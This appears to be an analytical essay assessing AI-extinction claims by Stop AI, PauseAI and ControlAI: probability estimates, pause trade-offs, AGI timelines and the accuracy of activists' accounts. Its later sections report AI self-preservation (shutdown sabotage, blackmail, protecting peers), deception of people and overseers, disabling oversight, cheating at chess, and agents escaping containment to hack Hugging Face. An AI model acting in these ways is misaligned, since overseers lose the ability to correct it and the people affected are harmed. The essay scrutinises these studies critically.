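Most arguments for existential risk concern an AI with the wrong goals. Ellen's conclusion is supposed to hold even if developers solve alignment, because selection would gradually wear away the goals they installed. The summary compares this to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells but a few survive and kill the host.

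Ellen defended the probability in the press release, but his argument sets no deadline. He wrote that failures build up "at some unknown rate" and that the risk passes 99% "over a long enough period". He also said the release's claim that AGI might arrive that same year made "no sense". Because the release put that claim beside a probability about the distant future, anyone who read the two together would have thought that almost certain extinction was also close.

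### What the critics said, and how Ellen answered

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, first objected to the work's style. In the discussion of Ellen's post, he listed what he considered classic signs of a crank, including claims to have proved that safe AI is impossible. He also reported that Paul Christiano had read some of the material and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

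Ellen replied that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, only that Landry had reasoned formally in his own notation. He thought Christiano had picked out one statement of the conclusion, misunderstood it and dismissed the whole project. He also asked why Anders Sandberg, a respected researcher on the long-term future, would be working with Landry if Landry were a crank. Kwa then conceded that superficial features could not show the work was worthless. Christiano's remark is a reason for outsiders to be wary, but it does not refute Landry's argument, because he made it about a single essay that he had only partly read.

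Kwa's objections to the reasoning itself were more useful. He asked why failures should build up until they become lethal. Semiconductor factories are highly automated, yet their failures do not build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that factories stay fairly safe because they depend on people. If a factory killed too many of its workers, the others would leave and it would close. A self-sufficient AGI would not face that pressure, so only its own control mechanisms would keep people safe. This answers the factory example well, but it does not show that those control mechanisms must fail.

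Kwa also compared the argument to one by Dan Hendrycks, who thinks natural selection could favour dangerous AI but suggests ways to counter this, such as limits on what AI systems can do and institutions that reward cooperation. Kwa thought nobody could be 99% confident of extinction as long as people might be able to give safe systems an advantage.

Another participant focused on the claim that risk adds up over time. If the chance of a fatal failure stays at 1% a year, the total passes 99% after 459 years. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%, no matter how many years pass. Anyone who concludes that catastrophe is nearly certain therefore has to explain why the annual risk would not fall.

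The same participant suggested that an AI could divide its power among several independent systems, so that if one went wrong, the others could restrain it. With five systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the annual risk of disaster would be about one in 100,000 if disaster required three to fail at once. Ellen objected that democracies work because people have similar needs, whereas the needs of machines and people differ. The calculation would not apply if every system drifted in the same direction, because their failures would no longer be independent, but Ellen had not shown that this would happen.

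Readers of an earlier post by Ellen had raised similar doubts. One objected in the discussion of *The Control Problem* that the point of a powerful aligned AI is to steer events instead of leaving them to selection. Ellen replied that AGI could not steer events well enough. Another asked why extinction was a "logical necessity" when machines could expand into the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the danger came from effects the machines would not track, whatever they decided to do. Both replies rely on step 4.

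### Which steps remain unproved

Ellen agrees that the limit on control is the crux. The summary accepts that no agent can predict all the consequences of its actions, which few critics would dispute. But it treats proving the stronger claim, that the control needed always exceeds the control possible, as beyond its scope. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that conveying the argument took long conversations and patience.

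People can sometimes control a system without predicting it perfectly. Nobody can follow every atom in a container of gas, but the pressure is easy to predict because the atoms' movements average out. The paths of three bodies orbiting one another are much harder to predict because small errors grow. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* uses both examples to ask whether the world is more like the gas or the orbiting bodies. The argument holds only if the world is like the orbiting bodies in the specific respects that human survival depends on.

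*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes Sandberg's proposal for studying this mathematically. A hash function scrambles information so thoroughly that a small change in the input gives an unrelated output. A simpler control system could not separate an AGI's harmless actions from its lethal ones if they were mixed together in this way, but it could avoid the lethal ones as a group if most of them resembled one another. The project set out to build and analyse such a model and had no result yet. Even a finished theorem would be about simplified functions, and someone would still have to show that real machinery behaves like them.

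Nobody has established how fast the selection would work either. One reader of the summary thought that extinction soon enough to matter would require an "incompetent superintelligence" that failed to monitor its own parts. The reply, that better monitoring cannot help with an impossible task, again assumes step 4. *Substrate Needs Convergence* even claims that building a safe self-sufficient AGI is "impossible in principle".

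None of the steps produces the 99% figure. If the argument is sound, extinction is certain in the long run, so the 99% can only be Ellen's confidence that it is sound. That confidence is hard to justify for a chain of five claims. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be 59%. For that chance to reach 99%, each claim would need to be about 99.8% certain.

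People who want AI development to stop have also asked Stop AI to drop the figure. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said he respected the protesters but strongly wished they would not tie Stop AI to it. Otherwise, he wrote, even their natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they "disagree with their claims about extinction being certain". The commenter titotal warned Ellen that readers would check the number and find that only "a fringe minority" of people worried about AI believed it. Ellen broadly agreed with titotal's advice on the press release but did not withdraw his argument.

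### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which does not depend on centuries of selection, starts from the fact that companies train AI systems without designing their inner workings, so nobody can choose or reliably check what a system will end up wanting. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can learn the behaviour while wanting something else. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They argue that instrumental convergence would then bring a superintelligence into conflict with people whatever it wanted, and that the superintelligence would win.

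The book's case for near-certainty, rather than serious danger, depends mainly on the claim that developers get only one attempt. They can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on them with AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

Some reviewers who take existential risk seriously were not persuaded. The philosopher William MacAskill considered evolution a poor comparison because AI developers can watch what training produces and change it, which evolution had no way to do. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected that the "one attempt" argument relies on a sudden leap in capability that the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of each generation before building the next.

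Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even with gradual progress, there will be a first system capable of defeating humanity, and it will face a choice that weaker systems never had. That is a good reason to expect danger, but to show that failure is nearly certain, they would also have to show that lessons from slightly weaker systems are almost useless.

PauseAI writes on its extinction page that even if almost every model behaves well, "a single rogue AI is all it takes". With enough attempts, one model will probably try to preserve itself, but it may not succeed. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, people contained them. The claim is defensible only if the rogue AI is also more capable than everyone and everything trying to stop it.

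The experts quoted on the website of If Anyone Builds It are alarmed, but most are much less certain of catastrophe than the title implies. Christiano's 2023 estimates are the easiest to compare with the title because they are also conditional on powerful AI being built. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of "AI doom" at 70%, and Hendrycks put it at more than 80%. A footnote also corrects Hinton's statement that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident, which it says would be "an insane degree of confidence".

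### Is a very high p(doom) "uncalibrated"?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. In an online discussion of PauseAI, one critic called anyone with a p(doom) above 90% "at the very least, uncalibrated", and said the same of people who are completely certain that AI will go very well. He was unsure whether a pause was a good idea and wished PauseAI showed more uncertainty about both the danger and the policy.

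Another participant doubted that most PauseAI supporters had a p(doom) that high. He guessed that supporters differed from the critic mainly in thinking a policy worth pursuing even if they might later change their minds about it. Neither he nor the critic had a survey of the members. The founder's 40% and the wording of the Core Positions suggest that the critic was describing part of the movement, but they do not show how large that part is.

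Calibration is also hard to test for forecasts of extinction, because the test requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes, and extinction can happen only once. The critic could more easily have argued that when well-informed people's estimates range from below 1% to above 90%, anyone near either end needs an unusually good reason to think all the others are wrong.

### Does a pause need certainty?

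The same critic argued that PauseAI's demand makes sense only for people who think extinction extremely likely. A calculation with invented numbers shows otherwise. Suppose that, without a pause, AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that a five-year pause would give researchers time to reduce the risk to 4%. On average, the pause would save 80 million lives (1% of 8 billion).

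A pause would also delay AI's benefits. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent 6 million of those deaths through better medicine, a five-year delay would result in up to 30 million more deaths. On average, the pause would still save at least 50 million more lives than it lost, even though extinction was unlikely with or without it.

| What changes | Lives the pause saves | Lives the delay costs, at most | Better choice |
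|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (risk falls from 5% to 4%) | 80 million | 30 million | Pause |
| AI could prevent 30 million deaths a year | 80 million | 150 million | No pause |
| The same, but the risk falls to 2.5% | 200 million | 150 million | Pause |
| AI prevents 6 million, but the risk falls only to 4.9% | 8 million | 30 million | No pause |
| The pause backfires and raises the risk to 5.5% | Minus 40 million | 30 million | No pause |

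The original risk is 5% in every row, yet the answer changes three times out of four. The answer depends on how much of the risk a pause removes, how much benefit AI would bring in the meantime, and whether a pause could make matters worse, for instance by stopping careful companies while reckless ones carry on. Someone who also counts the people who would be born in later centuries will give extinction far more weight and favour almost any pause that lowers the risk.

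Near-certainty makes the argument for a pause simpler. If extinction were 99% likely, AI's benefits would almost certainly never arrive, so people would lose very little by delaying them. An activist who puts the risk at 5% has to show that a pause would work and that it would be worth the delay.

The length of the ban matters too. A permanent ban that removed the whole 5% risk would save 400 million lives on average, but the lost benefits, at 6 million lives a year, would equal that after about 67 years. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban therefore depends more on a high probability of disaster than PauseAI's demand for a pause does.

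Activists also do not need to claim a 99% risk to get attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) applies the plane comparison to a one-in-10 risk and reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly see such numbers as a safety warning rather than a thought experiment.

### Claims about dates

Under the heading "We may not have much time left", PauseAI's extinction page says that the average prediction for weak AGI was 2055 in 2020 and "now sits at 2026". The page still said this in February 2026. The figures apparently come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, and 2026 was probably right when PauseAI wrote it. But a copy of Metaculus's list of AGI questions from 26 July 2026 gives a median of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI". The forecast had moved about two years later, and PauseAI had not updated its figure. Updating it would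 hardly have weakened the argument, since 2028 is still 27 years earlier than 2055.

"Weak AGI" is also less alarming than it sounds. To meet the Metaculus definition, a single system must pass a conversation test and a language test, do well at school-level mathematics and learn an old Atari game. None of these abilities would let it overpower humanity. The median forecast in July for a more demanding version, which Metaculus calls the first general AI system, was October 2032.

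Professional forecasters and researchers give later dates for stricter definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. ControlAI highlights much earlier dates. Its *Extinction from AI* quotes Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

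| Source | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, February 2026 copy | Weak AGI | 2026 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| ControlAI, quoting Kokotajlo | Superintelligence, in a scenario | End of 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI feasible | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
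| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The institute's dates are also conditional. They assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall median must be later than 2050. But the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The later dates are therefore no more settled than the earlier ones. The Metaculus figures reasonably support PauseAI's position that AGI is likely within a decade, but the institute's figures do not.

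ControlAI quotes Kokotajlo as saying "we may automate" AI research by 2027, which is weaker than a prediction. The same page quotes Dario Amodei as expecting AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. A campaigner who repeats only the earliest year presents the start of Amodei's range as his forecast.

Stop AI's dates have been the least accurate. In its October 2024 release, the group said that some experts thought AGI could arrive that year, but AGI did not arrive. In July 2025, Stop AI suggested that OpenAI's o3 model was "potentially AGI" because of its results on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, and added that Sam Altman had alluded to reaching AGI in 2025. The announcement that Stop AI cited said that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI, and its author did not think o3 had achieved it. OpenAI did not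 announce AGI in 2025.

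## Do activists describe AI systems' behaviour accurately?

A writer on the forum LessWrong called 1a3orn complained that PauseAI's page on AI risks seemed exaggerated, and objected that PauseAI had proposed regulating AI models above thresholds that harmless models had passed long before. The thresholds were a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Others replied that the page was out of date and that PauseAI US does not campaign in this way.

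### PauseAI's old thresholds

PauseAI did use both figures, but for different purposes. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) proposed requiring an international agency's approval for new training runs "above a certain size", and gave one billion parameters as an example. It wanted a halt only for general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which it defined as those that had over a trillion parameters, used over 10²⁵ operations in training, or were expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had replaced the comparison to GPT-4's abilities with the 86% score, roughly what GPT-4 achieved when OpenAI released it.

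The billion-parameter example is hard to defend. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and it struggled to write a coherent page. PauseAI exempted narrow systems, such as software for diagnosing cancer, from the halt but not explicitly from the approval rule. Read literally, the rule would have required a hospital to get an international agency's approval to train a modest image model.

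The 86% limit was out of date when PauseAI adopted it. OpenAI had reported a score of almost 89% for GPT-4o in May 2024, and millions of people were using that model without any catastrophe. The proposal applied to new training runs, so it would not have withdrawn GPT-4o. But the limit would have become stricter over time without anyone deciding to tighten it, because developers keep learning to reach the same score with smaller, cheaper models.

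PauseAI could reply that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, so a sensible limit has to be well below that point. A threshold is also a policy, so it cannot be false in the way a survey figure can. But setting it at a billion parameters implies that models above that size are risky enough to need special rules, which is not credible. In a forum comment, Tan raised the opposite worry, that the limit could miss dangerous improvements. Companies increasingly improve their results by giving a model more computing power while it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict.

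The defence of PauseAI US is partly right. PauseAI US summarises its own proposal as not building powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe, and the summary gives no numerical threshold. But PauseAI US (2024) referred readers to PauseAI's proposal for concrete steps, and on its donations page it describes the message of its protests as "in line with the PauseAI proposal".

The other defence, that the material was old, applies to more of PauseAI's site. In February 2026, the group's page on extinction risk still featured ChaosGPT, a 2023 stunt in which someone instructed a program built on GPT-4 to destroy humanity. The program searched for powerful weapons and posted a tweet about a Soviet hydrogen bomb. PauseAI acknowledges the instruction and how little came of it. Three other statements on the page matter more, because PauseAI uses them as evidence that the dangers it predicts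 have begun to appear or that companies are unprepared for them.

### Have models tried to preserve themselves "unprompted"?

PauseAI writes that there have been cases of "self-preserving unprompted, untrained behavior". The best-known evidence for such a claim comes from two sets of experiments in 2025, one on shutdown and one on blackmail.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the computer was about to shut them down. Some overwrote the shutdown command and carried on with the problems. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

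Google DeepMind researchers then examined the same set-up and reported in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as its main task. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, the resistance disappeared. The new wording also stopped it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. DeepMind was partly testing its own product and had a commercial interest in a harmless explanation, but anyone with access to the models can repeat the test.

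The original instruction was not very ambiguous, though. A clerk told to finish the filing but let the caretaker lock up doesn't need to be told which instruction takes priority. Seven failures in 100 is a poor record for a safety instruction, whatever caused them. Palisade's researchers had not claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they agreed that something like a drive to complete the task explained much of the behaviour.

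Anthropic's blackmail experiment provides better evidence of self-preservation. Its researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email, which contained messages showing that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. According to CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, nearly all of the 16 models tested were willing to blackmail him. Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* gives blackmail rates from 79% for DeepSeek's model to 96% for Claude when the model faced both replacement and a threat to its assigned goal.

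| Test | What the model was told | Model | How often it interfered or blackmailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A shutdown is coming | o3 | 79 of 100 runs |
| Shutdown | A shutdown is coming, and the model should allow it | o3 | 7 of 100 runs |
| Shutdown | Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | Never |
| Blackmail | The company will replace the model and abandon its goal | Claude | 96% |
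| Blackmail | The company will replace the model, but its goal is safe | Claude | 86% |
| Blackmail | No threat to the model or its goal | All | Never |

The 86% is the most important figure for PauseAI's claim. If models blackmailed Kyle only to protect their assigned goals, the rate should have fallen close to zero once those goals were safe. CivAI adds that many models still blackmailed him when the researchers gave them no goal. Anthropic described the scenarios as artificial and reported that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

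### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of these experiments. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers treated this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs.

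Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming by AI risk similar mistakes. They say these researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack proper comparisons, and describe models with words such as "willing" and "pretending" that assume intention. None of the main studies that Summerfield and colleagues discussed appeared to have been peer reviewed. They do not dismiss existential risk, and say that they want better evidence because they take it seriously.

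One of their objections is that a sinister story can make ordinary behaviour look frightening. Nobody would call a model a threat to humanity for wavering between two desserts after researchers told it to recommend one and also said the other was better. A model that receives conflicting instructions about a maths task and a shutdown may be wavering in the same way. DeepMind's result fits this explanation well.

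The explanation fits the blackmail results less well. That study did include comparisons, and the models stopped blackmailing when they were no longer threatened. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario left the model no other way to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material. The study therefore shows that the models can blackmail and will sometimes choose to without being told. It can't show how often they would do so in an office where they could email someone else to object.

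Researchers also disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reveals its motives. LawAI, a legal research group, quotes a run in which GPT-4.5 began with the "imminent threat of termination to my existence" before drafting its threat to Kyle. It argues that a court would treat such words from a human as proof of intent. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Neither comparison shows what happens inside the model, but a blackmail email would do the same harm whether or not the model was playing a role.

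The words "unprompted" and "untrained" are the weakest part of PauseAI's statement. Current models act only in response to an input, and in these experiments the input was a story about the model's removal. Nobody told the models to protect themselves, and as far as anyone knows, nobody deliberately trained them to. But companies train models to finish tasks, and the models learn from a vast amount of human writing in which people fight to stay alive. PauseAI could accurately say, in almost as few words, that "in tests, some models have resisted shutdown or replacement without being told to".

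### What the tests imply about instrumental convergence

DeepMind's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because PauseAI's extinction page relies on instrumental convergence, which requires no survival instinct, only a goal that the AI could not reach once it was switched off. A model that disables a shutdown command to finish its maths problems is doing what the theory predicts, on a very small scale. Activists who drop the suggestion of a survival instinct therefore lose little of their argument.

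But the theory also predicts that a system with the wrong goal would resist people even when they made their wishes clear, and the models in DeepMind's test did not resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of the theory, on which AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Staying switched on for another ten minutes may help a model achieve its goal even if having that much power would not. Thorstad examined the leading defences of the strong version and found that none establishes it.

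A 2026 study complicates DeepMind's explanation. *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (OECD, 2026) reports that researchers at two Californian universities found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without being told to, used deception to keep other AI systems from being shut down. Trying to finish its own task does not obviously explain why a model would protect a different one. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Repeating DeepMind's check, by stating plainly that the shutdown takes priority, would help here. If the models still lied, ambiguous instructions could not be the reason.

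### How campaigners retell the experiments

Campaigners have described these results with varying care. ControlAI writes on its website, in *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, that AI systems lie, blackmail "and even attempt to kill in testing scenarios" to avoid shutdown. The last part apparently refers to another version of Anthropic's experiment, in which the model could let the fictional executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The wording is dramatic, but the group does say that these were tests.

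In a post pinned to its Bluesky page, ControlAI (2025) wrote that AIs "are sabotaging their own shutdown mechanisms, blackmailing engineers". Someone who read only the post would assume that real engineers had been threatened, but the people blackmailed were fictional. The group evidently knew this, since it made the distinction elsewhere, and it could have done so here by adding "in tests".

PauseAI's Pittsburgh group did better on a flyer, which had just as little space. The group writes that AI "launched simulated nukes" and "planted simulated explosives", and links each claim to a study. It also writes that AI created 40,000 "chemical weapon candidates" in six hours. "Candidates" is a fair word, because the scientists only predicted that the molecules would be toxic. But they had deliberately set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, to warn others that this was possible.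 The example shows what people could do with AI, not what AI might do by itself.

A short popular summary can include the uncertainty. *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025), from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that is very worried about AI, lists many of the same experiments but says that the evidence is "far from conclusive", that most of the incidents took place in tests, and that in most cases nobody was harmed. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* likewise explains that researchers built most of the scenarios to make bad behaviour more likely and easier to detect.

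### Do AI systems deceive people to reach their goals?

PauseAI also claims there are "real examples of AI systems deceiving humans to achieve their goals". For several years the most famous example came from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 in 2023. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. It told a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit that it was a person with poor eyesight.

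Retellings usually leave out how much the researchers helped. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model could not. OpenAI never published the full exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. According to Big Think, GPT-4 may have worked out that pretending to be human would get the puzzle solved, or the lie may simply have been a likely continuation of the text. Either way, GPT-4 produced a false statement meant for a real person. This supports the word "deceiving", although people had chosen the goal and much of the method.

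Later experiments were better documented but often included strong encouragement. In its tests, Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. The models then found information suggesting that their developers wanted something else, and some disabled the oversight mechanism that stood in their way. The Future of Life Institute's account of the tests quotes Stuart Russell, who called the results the closest thing he had seen "to a smoking gun". The results do show that models can plan and carry out deception, but a model told that nothing else matters is partly following instructions when it ignores its developers.

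In another experiment, a model managing a fictional share portfolio traded on an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers called the result an "existence proof", meaning only that such behaviour can happen, and drew no conclusion about how likely it was. Some tests do give rates. Summerfield and colleagues report that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a much stronger program, while a DeepSeek model cheated in 8%. They accept the result for o3. However, the researchers who ran the chess tests also counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, and some of those may just have been bad chess.

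By 2026 PauseAI's statement no longer depended on experiments like these. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of them (57%). Because METR chose the cases for the agents' misbehaviour, and nobody knows how many ordinary tasks agents completed in the same period, these figures can't show how often agents deceive people.

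Another group of researchers collected hundreds of incidents from everyday use. Common Dreams reports that most of the deception was "low-stakes", though the researchers feared it could get worse. Some of the public evidence for such incidents is poor. One user quoted in the article was convinced that the chatbot Grok had been lying to him because it had "admitted" doing so. Chatbots can produce false confessions as easily as false answers, so a confession is weak evidence without other confirmation.

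The OECD's database of AI incidents reflects the change since 2025. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) classed the shutdown and blackmail tests as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. Less than a year later, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) classed a set of cases, including agents that had deleted people's emails without permission, as an "incident". The claim that AI systems deceive people in pursuit of goals is now well supported, though the harm has usually been minor, such as lost emails or a few wasted hours.

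### Has DeepMind stated a plan?

In February 2026, PauseAI still claimed on its extinction page that "DeepMind has not publicly stated any plan to solve the Alignment problem". It also claims on a flyer that the company "has not published any strategy".

This was false by then. Google DeepMind had published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of well over 100 pages, in April 2025. It describes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers would first try to train a model to have the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge answers too complicated for them to check alone. They would also monitor the model and restrict its access in case the training failed.

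The statement was already doubtful in 2023. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published by DeepMind researchers in 2018, had proposed solving the alignment problem by using human feedback to teach AI what people want. PauseAI could argue that this was a research direction and not a company's plan. That defence does not work for the 2025 paper, although the paper leaves many research problems open and nobody has shown that its methods would control a superintelligence.

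PauseAI would have a stronger case if it corrected its claim about a missing document and argued instead that no company has shown that its plan would work. That charge is more serious, and DeepMind can't answer it by publishing another document. PauseAI objects to OpenAI's plan to use AI to align AI because dangerous systems might arrive before any system capable of aligning them. Much of this objection also applies to DeepMind, which hopes for help from AI too.

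### What were the agents after in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. OpenAI later called the incident a warning about increasingly capable agents, according to Yeni Şafak. For activists, this was far stronger evidence than any story about Kyle, because the company and the damage were real.

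METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was being scored. It found no sign that the attack was primarily a bid for power or survival. This conclusion also needs some caution, because METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues' objection to such inferences applies to reassuring ones as well.

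The protesters Yeni Şafak interviewed in London did not misdescribe the incident. Chris, 33, warned that a future superintelligence might end human life "in its quest to attain further power". He distinguished this from what he called massive concerns about cyber security. But the article moves from the protesters' fears about extinction to the events of July, and a reader could easily conclude that the agents involved had been seeking power.

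An activist can accurately tell people that AI agents attacked a real company without permission, apparently to learn how to do well on a test. The incident also supports the activists' broader argument better than a story about machines that hate people would, because the agents had an ordinary goal and broke into somebody else's computers to achieve it. It doesn't show that agents with ordinary goals would go on to seize power from people, and these agents were contained.

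### Claims that came too early

The activists' strongest reply to these criticisms is that sceptics have a poor record of their own. In January 2022, Yann LeCun argued in a podcast that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on an exam that an earlier chatbot had nearly failed, and Caplan soon expected to lose the bet.

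AI capabilities have continued to advance quickly. Axios wrote in September 2026 that AI had made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and cyber capability in just a year. An activist who waited for conclusive evidence before warning about rogue agents would have warned people only after the Hugging Face incident.

This is a good reason to doubt confident claims about what AI will never do. It doesn't make every alarming claim accurate, because the accuracy of a claim about the present depends on what AI can do at the time. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him. It could not, so anyone who repeated the threat as a description of its abilities was wrong. Warnings that later systems might be able to do these things were early, and another Fortune (2026) article said "Now it can" when looking back in March 2026.

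PauseAI blurs this distinction when its page refers to a "real case of emergent power-seeking behavior". In 2023, Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on this question for AI Impacts. She considered the theoretical arguments for power-seeking strong and found real cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals but, according to AI Impacts' *A review of the empirical evidence for existential risk from AI*, no clear example of a system seeking power. An activist who claimed that year that there was one was going beyond the evidence, though there were good arguments, which did not depend on an example, that such behaviour was likely to appear as AI improved.

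## What does honesty require of activists who simplify?

On 12 February 2024, more than two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to Verdict. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had organised the protest with Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded Stop AI. Shortly beforehand, Elmore found and corrected a mistake in her description of the event, but one of the protesters thought the new version was still misleading. She and the protester disagreed about how much an activist may leave out of a short message, a question that also applies to flyers and slogans.

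### What was wrong with the protest description

Elmore had planned a general protest against OpenAI about six weeks in advance. On 10 January, the company deleted the words "military and warfare" from the banned uses in its usage policy, and reports that it was working for the Pentagon followed a week later. Elmore made this the protest's "small ask", a specific demand tied to the news, alongside the usual "big ask" of a pause. Her description of the protest, which PauseAI (2024) also published, called on OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and said that nobody could trust a company that revised its "ethical and safety boundaries" for convenience. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quoted both statements, so her wording also reached people who never saw a flyer.

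In the first version, Elmore wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, when she meant its usage policy. The charter sets out the company's mission, while the usage policy tells customers what they may do with its products. She had started using "charter" for both documents, and her proofreaders did not notice. She was horrified when she found the mistake, because she could have slandered OpenAI. She spent hours replacing the word everywhere it had spread, added a note about the correction, and told the protesters in their group chat. The copy on PauseAI's website has the asterisk but not the note.

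Mikhail Samin, who took part in the protest, thought she had corrected the less important problem. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) accepted that the charter mistake was honest but objected to what the description still left out. OpenAI had announced work on open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was talking to the Pentagon about preventing suicide among veterans. Its policy still banned using its products to develop weapons. The policy also covered only the public service, so in his view it had never stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the military.

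Some protesters had drawn the wrong conclusion, and three whom Samin spoke to the next day were surprised to learn what the work involved. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come to oppose military uses of AI that might help Israel. Samin's housemate lost interest in going after hearing the details. Many people in AI safety belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Samin asked the movement to create "mechanisms" against misleading messages, and suggested that outsiders check the facts in final drafts and that stronger norms discourage people from acting alone.

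Elmore answered that she had failed her own standard of accuracy, that she would hold PauseAI US to the same standard, and that her first employee would check all future communications. But she said PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and would not submit to EA mechanisms. She also defended the demand itself, arguing that harmless work for the military was "a foot in the door" to other work. Later in the discussion, she conceded that she and her proofreaders knew the subject so well that they had not expected readers to think of weapons. She also wished she had removed the language that accused OpenAI of hypocrisy.

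She and Samin disagree about what she knew. He says he warned her on 31 January that "taking the Pentagon as a client" would sound like help with offensives. She says she thought he wanted more detail than would fit. Much of their correspondence is private, so outsiders cannot settle this.

Elmore was right that EA has no authority over her group, and most of the group's supporters may never have heard of EA. But readers of a press release are entitled to an accurate impression whether or not its writer belongs to EA, and by Elmore's own account, the description did not give them one.

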